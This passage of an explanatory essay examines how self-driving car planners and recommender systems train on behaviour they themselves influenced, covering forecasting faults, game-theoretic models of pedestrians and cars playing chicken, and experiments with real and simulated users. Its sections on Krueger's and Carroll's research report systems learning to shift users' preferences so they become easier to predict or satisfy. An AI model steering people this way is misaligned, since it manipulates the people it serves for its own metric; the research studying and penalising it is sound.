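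Tang and colleagues objected that a conditional forecast treats the other driver as if he had been told the plan in advance. In their example, a human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way. Instead it accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. According to the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. In repeated simulations of this manoeuvre, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when he did, he began to brake much later than the forecast implied.

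The reason is similar to the one at the crosswalk. In ordinary traffic, a slower car accelerates like that mainly when the other car is already holding back. So the model predicts from the acceleration that the other driver will yield, even though in this case the robot would have accelerated whether or not the other driver was holding back.

They then looked for the fault in Trajectron++, a leading forecasting model at the time, using nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They split the car's next six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part helped the model forecast other road users' movements during the first two seconds. Nobody can react in the first two seconds to something a car does in the fifth, so the later parts should have contributed nothing, but on one measure of accuracy each contributed about a third as much as the first. Their contribution almost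 vanished when the researchers blocked the channel through which the car's later movements could affect earlier forecasts.

Ordinary accuracy tests may favour the faulty model. Compared with a model that was not given the car's plan, the original version improved by 13.4 percent on a measure of the probability assigned to the paths people took, while the repaired version improved by only 4.8 percent. The two versions were equal on average distance from the true path. Tang and colleagues argue that a conditional model will always score better if accuracy on recordings is the only criterion, because the recorded drivers were reacting to the people around them. The experiment does not show how often the fault would lead to a dangerous decision on a road, and the researchers say this would be difficult to measure even with road tests.

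### When the model can't see what the driver saw

Preventing the model from using future information would not fix the crosswalk forecast, because the events already happen in the right order. The driver sees the pedestrian, the car goes and the pedestrian waits. The forecast goes wrong because the driver could see something that is missing from the model's inputs. Tang and colleagues recognise that their test is only a basic requirement.

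*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, analyses this kind of mistake with a simple game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's games learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. If the model plays without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will win, although its chance is one half. The model makes this error, which the researchers call a self-delusion, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. That inference would be reasonable if the expert had made the choice.

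A planner that has learned from good drivers can make the same mistake by treating its own decision to go as evidence that the pedestrian is hesitant. The report's remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions, which means averaging over the hidden possibilities using the probabilities they had before the action. For the crosswalk, this gives the 60 percent. The calculation needs an estimate of how many pedestrians are hesitant and how each kind responds, which can't be obtained from logs alone if they don't identify which pedestrians are hesitant.

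Ortega and colleagues also show that the two forecasts agree when the model can observe the hidden fact. A model that could tell exactly who was hesitant would forecast 95 percent for one person and 25 percent for another, and both forecasts would be right however the car behaved. This is a good reason to read body language. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) presents a person's pose as a way to judge whether someone on a corner wants to cross, is waiting for the car to pass or is just standing there.

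Partial information may help less than hoped. Suppose the model reads posture correctly for 80 percent of each group, while human drivers still respond to what each person is really like. In the logs, 93 percent of people who look hesitant wait when a car goes, but only 81 percent would wait if cars always went. For people who look determined, the figures are 73 percent and 39 percent. The gap is larger for the people less inclined to wait, because a driver who went in front of someone who looked determined usually had some reason to think the look was misleading.

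### Do current planners still make the mistake?

The planners that have done best on nuPlan, a widely used simulation benchmark, have mostly avoided exaggerating the car's influence on other road users, because their forecasts don't depend on the car's own plan. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest earlier planners that reason about other road users assume that each one keeps a constant velocity. These planners are more likely to be too cautious.

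*INTERACT* restores the reaction by using a forecasting model called SMART to predict how other road users would respond to each of a small set of possible manoeuvres. Its planner then adjusts each manoeuvre slightly, staying close enough to the original for the predicted response still to apply. SMART generates everyone's movements one short step at a time, and the planner replaces the car's generated steps with the planned ones. In the forecast, other road users therefore respond only to what the car has already done, which avoids the fault in Trajectron++. The planner set a new record on nuPlan, with its largest gains in the situations where road users interact most.

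Mustafa and colleagues also use SMART in this stepwise way. For each possible plan, they generate several responses, some cooperative and some not, and assess the risk of collision across all of them. The car can then move forward a little to see how others react before it commits. The researchers present this as protection against the tendency of leader-follower planners to drive aggressively, and in their simulations it was safer and more efficient than conventional planning.

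Either approach may still make the mistake in the crosswalk example. SMART learned from recordings in which a bold move by one driver was often a sign that another was holding back. When a planner inserts a bold move, SMART may still treat it as evidence that another driver is holding back. This is an inference from how the models work, and the size of the error would depend on how much of what drivers notice is missing from the data. Standard tests are unlikely to settle whether the error occurs. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks typically evaluate forecasts that don't depend on the car's plan.

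The direct way to find out how pedestrians would respond to a car that acted differently would be to make cars go regardless of who is in front of them, which nobody can responsibly do. *BranchDrive* (2026) does something similar in simulation by rerunning the same scene and forcing the car to take a different action for 2.5 seconds. The reruns don't restore exactly the same state, so *BranchDrive* warns against reading the differences as exact causal effects. A simulation also can't show how real pedestrians would respond unless it already models them correctly.

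Another approach is to take a recorded encounter and ask what would have happened had the car acted differently. If the car gave way and the pedestrian strode across without looking up, that is evidence that he was determined to cross, and a good answer should use it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that driving world models, which generate what a car would see after a given action, use only what came before the decision. They tested two such models on an easier problem, in which the other road users do the same thing whatever the car does, and the models' direct predictions still did not match the true outcomes.

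Errors like these matter only if the forecasts affect the plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this by altering the internal forecasts that three trained driving models made about a nearby vehicle. The car's planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases, or about 62 percent. This supports the first step of the loop for these models, although the plan stayed the same in more than a third of cases.

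The public evidence for Waymo's fleet is indirect. Waymo says it trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. If the simulated pedestrians had learned their behaviour from logs like those in the example, they would wait too readily, and the software could learn that going first is safer than it is. Waymo's large record of driverless miles might reduce this problem, because it includes many reactions to the cars' own decisions. But a driverless car also chooses when to go based on who is there, so training the next model on its logs can introduce the same error as training on human drivers' logs did.

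### Separating what people want from what they will do

*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Yielding* (2023), a US patent application, suggests a partial solution. It describes a model that gives separate scores for whether a person intends to cross and whether they will cross. Someone who wants to cross but seems likely to wait for traffic scores high on intent and low on action. The car may then continue, or it may brake if it determines that a courteous driver would probably yield. So the same forecast can lead to either result, depending on a rule about courtesy that accurate prediction alone doesn't supply.

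The application also explains how developers could label the training examples, which may come from vehicles driven by people or by software. The recorded data show whether someone crossed. A person could be labelled as intending to cross if they crossed at what a human labeller judged to be the first safe opportunity. This would identify many of the people who wanted to cross but were recorded only as waiting. It might still miss a person who gave up and walked to another corner. A person who had learned not to approach the curb while a robotaxi was coming would be even harder to identify.

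Waymo holds a related patent, Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan (2024), *Pedestrian intent yielding*, which it filed in 2022. The patent describes a model that takes a forecast of a person's intent and produces a score for whether the car should yield because of it. A car built this way could stop for somebody it correctly expects to wait, which would interrupt the loop at its first step. But the patent doesn't show whether Waymo's cars use this model, and the design leaves open where the company sets the threshold for yielding.

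### Recommenders that train on their own suggestions

A recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or products that a person sees, also learns from behaviour it has influenced. It records what people clicked on among the things it showed them, but has little data on what they would have chosen otherwise. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) called this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated users whose true preferences they knew, and compared recommenders that were trained once with recommenders that kept retraining on the choices they had influenced. Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike than an ideal recommender would have, without making users better off. Some users lost more than others from the growing similarity.

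The preferences in that simulation stayed fixed and only the choices changed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the preferences change too. In their model, a user's interest in an item changes with what the system shows and whether the user clicks. They called the process degenerate if interests drift without limit from where they started. Interests drifted fastest under the recommenders that predicted them most accurately, because those recommenders kept offering what users already liked. Showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones slowed the drift. These results come from mathematical analysis and simulation, and they assume that exposure strengthens interest, which would not hold for someone who tires of seeing the same thing.

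A platform might also deliberately change people's behaviour to match its forecasts. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how a platform can predict what a user will do, then push the user towards that behaviour before the prediction is checked. For example, it might forecast that someone will spend twenty minutes in an app, and send notifications until he has. This is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense.

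### Hidden incentives to change the data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system might learn to steer its users without anyone intending it. Ordinary training on a fixed batch of data doesn't reward this, since the model can't change data already collected. An incentive to change users still exists outside this training, but the training doesn't expose the model to it.

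The researchers showed that an outer layer of training can expose a system's incentive to influence its users. Their method trains several copies of a system side by side and periodically replaces the weaker copies with altered versions of the stronger ones. If each copy keeps its own users, a copy whose users have become easier to predict will score better and be copied more often. To test for this, they built a simple game in which one action slightly lowers the reward in the current round but improves the conditions for later rounds. A system optimising only for the current round should never take that action. Systems with the outer layer sometimes did, and in a simulated news recommender they improved their performance partly by shifting the users. Moving the copies between groups of users removed the advantage, because no copy then benefited from the changes it had caused.

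The company in the running example would create the same incentive if it kept whichever forecast did best on the road. It might, for instance, run different software in different cities for months before choosing.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure such a shift before it happens. They trained a model on past interactions to infer how users' preferences change with what they see. They then used it to forecast preferences under a recommender not yet deployed, and compared the forecast with a reference, such as how preferences would have developed without its interference. The users were simulated, so the researchers could check their estimates against the true preferences, and the estimates were good. They also found that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period shifted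 preferences to make users easier to satisfy, and that a penalty could prevent much of this while keeping users engaged.

The method has the same problem as at the crosswalk, because it must predict how people will respond to something they have not yet experienced. With real users, it would work only if past recommendations had varied enough to show how different people respond. Choosing a reference is also a value judgment. For pedestrians, the reference might be their behaviour before robotaxis arrived, but at a crosswalk like Fowler's, that would treat as natural the habits that human drivers had already imposed.

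### What experiments on real users have found

Experiments with people give a more mixed picture than the simulations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site built to resemble YouTube. The researchers altered YouTube's real recommendations to offer some participants a balanced choice of political videos and others a slanted one. The changes had limited effects on policy opinions, and the researchers could not detect a consistent effect. Two of the researchers, Chaney and Stewart, had also simulated the feedback loop. The exposure was short, however, so the experiments could have missed a slow drift over years.

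In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. The effect was small. Showing fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more cooled them by about the same amount.

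The most relevant finding for habits comes from an experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which assigned about 5,000 US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not produce a comparable movement back. This seems to be partly because people kept following accounts they had started to follow while the algorithm was on. The result is field evidence that a system's past influence can persist, which the original theory of performative prediction leaves out. The experiment concerns political opinions on one platform, but it makes it harder to assume that people return to their old behaviour once a system stops influencing them.

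All three experiments mainly measured what people thought, felt or did online. None shows whether a recommender had made its users easier to predict, so the evidence for the incentive that Krueger and Carroll studied still comes largely from simulations.

### What carries over to giving way

The problem of training on one's own effects is almost the same for self-driving cars as for recommenders. Each system records how people respond to what it did, but not how they would have responded to something else. A recommender can fill some of this gap with little risk by showing a few items at random, but a car can't safely choose at random whether to yield to people in a crosswalk.

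Predictable people are useful to both recommenders and robotaxis, but for partly different reasons. A recommender's owner usually wants engagement, and a user with narrow, stable tastes is easier to keep engaged. A robotaxi company wants short, smooth and safe trips. Pedestrians who always walked out in front of its cars would be perfectly predictable, but they would make trips slow. The company therefore has a reason to prefer pedestrians who wait, even when it can predict either behaviour equally well. Distelzweig and colleagues score their planner's paths partly on progress, which could favour paths that lead pedestrians to wait even where a reward for accurate prediction would be neutral.

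The risk of a crash limits how far this can go. If a recommender wrongly predicts a click, the error has almost no consequences, and the system may never learn what the person wanted. If a car wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, it has to brake hard or may hit him, and either event will attract its developers' attention. This discourages overly bold driving, but it doesn't reveal when a car has mistakenly gone first past someone who wanted to cross but stayed on the curb.

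Recommenders also have more opportunity to change a particular person. They can follow one user for years and adjust to each click, while a car usually forecasts a stranger's movements after watching for a few seconds. Any gradual change in how pedestrians behave at crosswalks would have to come from habits that many people share, and it would affect pedestrians who had never agreed to use the service. What someone watches is largely a private choice, and choosing a different video does not oblige the recommender to do anything, whereas a pedestrian who steps off the curb can make the car stop.

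## The game of chicken between a person and a forecasting machine

A pedestrian who steps off the curb can make a car stop, but she gets hurt if it doesn't. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each player wants to go while the other yields, and the worst outcome for both is that neither yields.

Suppose passing first is worth +1 and waiting while the other passes is worth −1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. The numbers are invented, and the pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

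| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −100, −100 | +1, −1 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. One equilibrium is for the car to go and the pedestrian to wait. If the car goes, she does best to wait, because −1 is better than −100, and if she waits, the car does best to go. The same reasoning with the roles swapped gives a second equilibrium, in which she goes and the car waits. The payoffs don't favour either one, so which of them a street settles into must depend on something else, such as law, custom or what each side has learned to expect.

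To see how much those expectations matter, let q be the chance that the car goes. The pedestrian's average payoffs are:

Stepping out: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−100) = 1 − 101q

Waiting: (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q

Stepping out is better for her when 1 − 101q is greater than −q, which happens when she thinks the probability q that the car will go is below 1 percent. At exactly 1 percent she has no preference. The same calculation applies to the car, so there is a third equilibrium in which each goes at random 1 percent of the time. They would then crash once in 10,000 encounters and both wait in 98 percent of them.

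A small change in how people believe cars behave can reverse who waits, even when nearly all the cars stop. If people believe that one car in 200 will fail to stop, they should step out, because stepping out is worth 0.495 on average and waiting is worth −0.005. If they believe that one in 50 will fail to stop, they should wait, because stepping out is worth −1.02 and waiting is worth −0.02.

The 1 percent threshold depends on setting the harm of a crash at 100. For a harm of C, the threshold is 1/C, so a teenager who puts the harm at 50 would step out if the chance of a crash were below 2 percent, while a parent with a pram who puts it at 1,000 would need the chance to be below 0.1 percent. If everyone had the same threshold, the share of people who wait would jump from none to all as the cars became less likely to stop. If thresholds varied, the share would instead climb steeply over a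 narrow range, which is one way to get the S-shaped response and the tipping point described earlier.

The matrix treats each choice as final, so it describes the last moment when either side could change course. Before then, a car can go ahead on a weaker forecast because it can still brake if the forecast is wrong. The planner in the previous section's example went whenever the forecast probability of the person waiting was above 80 percent, as if the penalty for a conflict were 5 instead of 100. A penalty of 5 may be about right for a hard stop, but it is too low for a collision.

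### Millard-Ball's argument

The best-known use of this game to predict the future of streets is *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, by the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball (2018). Millard-Ball starts from the claim that on most streets today pedestrians yield to cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and there is always some chance that a driver is drunk or distracted.

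1. Automated vehicles avoid risk and obey the law, so they will stop for a person in front of them.
2. Pedestrians know this.
3. Pedestrians will therefore go first.

In the matrix, human drivers keep q above the threshold, and automated cars would lower it below that. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that riding in an automated car would be like driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

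Manufacturers have strong reasons to avoid hitting people. The *Maclean's* article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* says Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for their vehicles' collisions, and concludes that the cars would have to avoid any contact with pedestrians and cyclists. But a car can avoid hitting people without giving way to them, as the robotaxis did when they drove past Fowler at the edge of the crosswalk but stopped when he darted out. The q that matters to a pedestrian is the chance that the car keeps going if she actually walks into its path. That chance could be far below 1 percent even for a car that drives past most people who hesitate. The premise about risk can therefore be true even if careful pedestrians keep waiting.

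There is also a physical limit. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary of his own argument, adds the proviso that sight lines and speeds must leave enough distance to brake. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs about 17 metres to stop even in a hard emergency stop, braking at 7 metres per second squared, so nobody can safely step out 10 metres in front of it, however cautious its software is.

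The second premise is that people know automated vehicles will defer to them, or will discover it when they meet some (The Register, 2016). But they would find it hard to learn from experience how often the vehicles fail to stop. Someone who had stepped out in front of 100 robotaxis and seen every one stop still couldn't rule out a failure rate of 3 percent. They would need to see about 300 stops in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent. Most people will have to rely on the vehicles' reputation, and one widely reported crash might influence them more than hundreds of uneventful crossings.

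Pedestrians would also need to recognise an automated car when they saw one. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that they can, because the cars will probably look different. If pedestrians can't tell the cars apart, they have to judge by the average car. Suppose that human drivers fail to stop 3 percent of the time and automated cars never do. The average failure rate would fall below 1 percent only once automated cars made up more than two thirds of the traffic. Until then pedestrians would wait for every car, and soon afterwards they might stop waiting for any, including those with human drivers, which would still be dangerous.

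Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if fear of a crash is the main thing that keeps people on the curb. Michieli and Badia show how easily a fine can change the result. They modelled a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can yield, cycle across or dismount and walk. With the payoffs they chose, an automated car always does best to stop, and the cyclist, knowing this, rides across. They then added a fine for crossing that was certain to be imposed and large enough to wipe out most of the gain. Yielding became the cyclist's best choice whatever the car did, and the only equilibrium was for the cyclist to yield and the car to go. In the matrix above, any certain fine greater than 1 would have the same effect. Real fines for crossing are seldom certain, so they would have to be much larger, or the police would have to enforce them much more consistently.

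Local custom also affects who yields. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, in Millard-Ball's account of present-day streets, drivers don't expect anyone to step out where pedestrians usually wait, which makes crossing riskier and gives pedestrians more reason to wait. The custom thus selects one of the two equilibria and keeps it in place. According to the article, such customs will become irrelevant once cars always yield. However, a car that learns from recordings of local traffic also learns the local custom, and may help to keep it going.

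The argument is a deduction from a model, and its conclusion depends on numbers that Millard-Ball could not measure in 2016. He said in *Driving Change*, an article in UC Santa Cruz's magazine, that he wanted to step in front of an automated vehicle but always noticed them a bit too late. Observations of slow automated minibuses and of drivers cutting in on automated cars offer the argument some support. But the step from "the car will not hit me" to "I go first" is weakest for the people who most need protection, who may tolerate very little risk and not want to test whether the car will stop.

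### Why the better forecaster loses

Automated cars that could foresee exactly what each pedestrian was about to do would lose at chicken. This follows from an argument by the political scientist Steven Brams. In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, Brams (2007) used game theory to ask how an all-knowing being would fare against ordinary people. In chicken, the ordinary player decides to go. The all-knowing player foresees this and must choose between −100 for going too and −1 for giving way, so it gives way. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience.

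A human driver can win at chicken by fixing his move in advance so that the other driver has to adapt, but the other driver must see that he has done so. The classic method is to rip off the steering wheel in full view. Against a perfect forecaster, the decision is enough without the display. But the ordinary player has to know that she is facing such a forecaster, as Brams notes in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. A pedestrian who doesn't know that the car can foresee her choice has no reason to rely on that foresight.

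The car's foresight doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) gives a general formula for a player facing a forecaster that is right with probability p and acts on its forecast. With the payoffs above, a pedestrian who steps out gets +1 if the car has predicted it and −100 if it hasn't, for an average of 101p − 100. If she waits, she gets −1 if the car has predicted that and 0 if it hasn't, for an average of −p. Stepping out is better when p exceeds 100/102, or about 98 percent. If the car could still brake after a wrong forecast, so that she got only a fright worth −5, the threshold would fall to about 71 percent.

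The Waymo pedestrian classifier described earlier was right in 98 percent of its test cases. This suggests that forecasts are already good enough for a determined person to exploit, at least where the car has room to brake. It doesn't show that Waymo's cars are at the threshold, because the figure covers both people who were crossing and people who weren't, and the cars don't rely on one forecast alone.

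Being predictable to a good forecaster is not always an advantage. Brams and Kilgour identify eight two-player games other than chicken in which accurate prediction leads both sides to cooperate. In those games, the forecaster's best reply to uncooperative behaviour leaves the other player worse off, which gives that player a reason to cooperate. In chicken, the forecaster's best reply to aggression is to give way, which rewards the aggressive player.

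Brams thought the paradox could be resolved by changing the rules to let players keep responding to each other after their first choices. The philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that it has no resolution in normal games, and that omniscience is not the only divine attribute that would be a handicap in them. The dispute matters less for traffic. Cars and pedestrians do respond to each other as they approach, but at some point one of them can no longer stop, and the other has to adapt.

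So a machine gains priority by commitment rather than by predicting individuals well, and one way to commit is to ignore the individual. Suppose a car acts only on the average for the street, whoever is at the curb. If 99.5 percent of people there wait, going is its best choice by the matrix above, and it always goes. A determined pedestrian can't change that forecast, so she waits too. The share who wait rises towards 100 percent, and the crude forecast becomes more accurate. If the car instead predicted each person perfectly, it would stop for her, because she was going to step out.

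The car wouldn't have to ignore people very often. Suppose it predicts each person's choice perfectly and usually responds to it, but occasionally drives on regardless. A pedestrian who waits always gets −1, because the car goes in either case. By a similar calculation to the one before, stepping out stops being worthwhile once the car drives on regardless in more than about 2 percent of encounters. No company could openly run cars like that, since they would hit people who had stepped out. Speed is a more realistic form of commitment. A fast-approaching car becomes unable to stop in time while it is still far away, and anyone watching can see that.

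The leader-follower planners described in the previous section are consistent with this, because with them the car moves first. Such a planner loses its advantage if the person has already decided and the car has to adapt to her.

Accurate forecasts of individual pedestrians would therefore tend to shift priority from some pedestrians to others, regardless of their effect on the cars. A car that could distinguish between the hesitant and determined pedestrians described in the previous section would stop for the determined ones and drive past the hesitant ones, including those who wanted to cross just as much but were more afraid. Fowler's experience is consistent with this pattern.

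### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied why planners that ignore people's reactions stop a robot in dense crowds even though a path usually exists. Earlier researchers had blamed uncertain forecasts. If the software forecasts each person's movement separately and allows for everywhere each might go, the forecasts soon cover all the free space.

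Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty had little to do with why robots freeze. People get through crowds because everyone adjusts a little and makes room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues that even a robot with perfect predictions of where everyone would walk could freeze if it had no model of cooperation. Later crowd tests support Trautman and Krause. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as human operators steering by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A leading planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

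Researchers on automated vehicles now use the same name for a different problem, in which vehicles can't make progress because people have learned that the vehicles always yield (Camara and Fox, 2022, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*). Trautman and Krause's robot freezes because it doesn't predict that people will make room, although they would, so better forecasting can free it. Better forecasting can't free Camara and Fox's vehicle, because it already predicts correctly that people won't make room. By Brams's reasoning, these correct forecasts may even be part of the problem.

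If a robot predicts that people will step aside, it will move towards them more readily, and people who step aside will confirm the prediction. But if people learn that the robot stops whenever they hold their ground, they could stop giving the cooperation that its planner relies on.

### Sequential Chicken

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and each side can see the other slow down or keep going. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox et al., 2018) models this as a series of small games of chicken. It divides the car's path and the pedestrian's path into squares that meet at a collision point. On each turn, both players choose at the same moment to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both want to arrive soon, but a collision is much worse for each of them than a delay. They can't swerve or stop completely, and they can signal only through their speed.

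Let v(y, x) be what the two players can expect when the car is y squares from the collision point and the pedestrian is x squares from it. Their choices lead to one of four new positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The value of the present position is the equilibrium value of this small game, whose payoffs are the values of later positions. This recursion ends because both players always move forward, so they eventually pass or collide. A computer starts from those endings, whose values are known, and works backwards.

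We can see the pattern in a simplified version with the payoffs used above. Suppose the players are level. If exactly one of them slows, the other passes first, and they get −1 and +1. If both slow or both press on, they are still level and play again one turn closer. If they are still level after the last turn, they crash. Let V be what a player can expect if they remain level, and let s be the probability that the other player slows. Pressing on gives s + (1 − s)V, and slowing gives sV − (1 − s). The two are equal when

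s = (V + 1) / (2V)

On the last turn, V is −100, so s is 0.495 and a player can expect about −50. That expected value becomes V for the turn before, and the calculation repeats for each earlier turn.

| Turns left | Chance that each player slows on this turn | Chance of a crash from here |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 35% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 46% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 49% | 25% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 50% |

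When the players are far apart, each almost always presses on because the other still has plenty of time to give in. As they get closer, the chance that each slows rises only towards one half, so a small risk of a crash remains, about 1 percent from eight turns away. Fox and colleagues found the same in the full model: as long as position is the players' only signal, optimal play must leave some chance of a collision. This risk is the vehicle's credible threat. If the vehicle always slowed, pedestrians would never have to, and it would freeze again. If the penalty for a crash were a million instead of 100, the risk in the simplified version would fall to about one in a million, given enough turns.

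Camara and Fox present this threat as a way to get vehicles moving again, and it does let them pass first in about half of even encounters. But in the simplified version, with eight turns left, each player can expect −1.01. If the car gave way at once, it would get −1 and the pedestrian would get +1. The threat therefore gains the car nothing once crashes are counted in full, and it leaves the pedestrian about 2 points worse off. The car gains nothing because a player who is willing to choose at random must expect to do equally well from either choice, and one of the choices is to give way. A company would benefit only if it didn't bear the full loss from a crash, or if people came to give way so early that the threat was never carried out. Camara and Fox call occasional deliberate crashes undesirable and unethical, and look for milder penalties, such as coming uncomfortably close to people.

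It is less clear how the model treats the greater harm a crash does to a pedestrian than to a car. Camara and Fox report that the weaker side yields more as a result. But in the one-round matrix, when both sides choose at random in equilibrium, the pedestrian yields less often than the car. If a crash has a payoff of −1,000 for the pedestrian and −100 for the car, the car goes only 0.1 percent of the time and the pedestrian 1 percent, because each side must go just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going and yielding. Chicken has several equilibria, and Fox and colleagues had to propose a new rule for choosing among them. The theory's predictions about vulnerable people depend partly on which equilibrium is chosen.

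People may not play any of these equilibria. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) linked a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator and had 32 pairs of people meet at virtual crossings, 40 times per pair. Behaviour varied greatly between pairs. A model in which people gradually form preferences and guess at each other's preferences had about 70 percent less prediction error than a standard equilibrium model. This isn't a direct test of Sequential Chicken, because the drivers were human and the equilibrium models treated each encounter as a single game. The results are still a good reason to doubt that real pedestrians would respond to a 1 percent risk as exactly as the matrix requires.

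### Soni and Fox's experiment

To use Sequential Chicken, a company would need to know how much delay people will accept to avoid a crash. Estimates from experiments vary enormously with the setting. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), eight pairs of people played Sequential Chicken as a board game, sometimes for chocolates, and seemed to care more about saving time than about avoiding collisions. Camara and Fox describe two later studies. In one, pairs of people walking towards a crossing point in a laboratory behaved as if they would accept a delay of about 3 seconds to avoid a collision. In the other, people facing a simulated car in virtual reality behaved as if they would accept a nearly unlimited delay.

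Soni and Fox's *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* describes the first test with a real automated vehicle. The software of the small, single-passenger vehicle chose between full and half speed every half second by playing Sequential Chicken, treating a crash as being as bad as a 100-second delay. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. They were told that it would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first, as a human driver would.

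Of the 5,773 positions the researchers recorded, 572 were conflict states, in which the two would have collided if both had kept going. The pedestrian won 57 percent of these and the vehicle 43 percent. The pedestrian slowed down immediately in 26 percent of the conflict states. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from around zero at 4 metres from the collision point to nearly one close to it, following the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. A crash cost of 3 seconds fitted this behaviour best.

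The safety precautions had a large effect on that figure. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, much slower than a stroll. To match it, participants had to put one foot on every tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal pace. A collision at that speed would hardly have hurt. A person on board also held a switch that cut the motors when released. Participants knew that this person would stop the vehicle if they were in danger, although an emergency stop counted as a failed crossing. The three who forced emergency stops to test the operator said that they wouldn't have been so aggressive without this protection.

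A crash penalty of 3 seconds is therefore very weak evidence of how people value their lives in traffic, where Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds. If one second is the unit in the matrix, a pedestrian with a crash penalty of 3 should step out whenever the chance that the car will go is below one third. Anyone who followed that rule on a real street would soon be seriously injured. Soni and Fox suggest that the figure may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss, because the model counts a crash whenever both players are in the same square, even if they don't touch.

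The 57 percent figure doesn't measure how often pedestrians would win on a street where nobody moved the vehicle's starting point. After each crossing the pedestrian won, the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the collision point, and after each one she lost, farther away. This produced more close contests, but it also pushed the results towards an even split. In addition, the 572 states came from only 540 crossings, so some crossings supplied more than one state, and the states are not independent trials.

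The experiment gives some evidence that people will give way to a slow machine that doesn't always yield, and that they do so more as it gets closer. It had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always stopped, so it can't show how much of the waiting was due to the risk that the vehicle wouldn't stop. The software used only the current positions, with no memory of earlier encounters. The published results pool each person's 20 crossings, so they can't show whether participants grew bolder or more cautious as they went along.

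## How people change after repeated encounters with automated vehicles

In the second step of the proposed loop, people learn to wait. To test this, researchers have to follow the same people from early encounters to later ones. The few experiments that have done so took place mostly in simulators, and participants usually learned to push ahead instead.

### Drivers who learned to pass

A leader-follower planner chooses a move that makes giving way the human's best response. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the same driver repeatedly meets such a car. Forty-five people took part online and ten in a driving simulator. Each met the automated car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

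Participants earned points for progress along the road and for avoiding collisions. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the human driver down without a crash, but not for its own progress. It treated every encounter as a new game, so it took no account of what the driver had learned from earlier ones. It assumed that the driver would respond in whatever way earned the most points.

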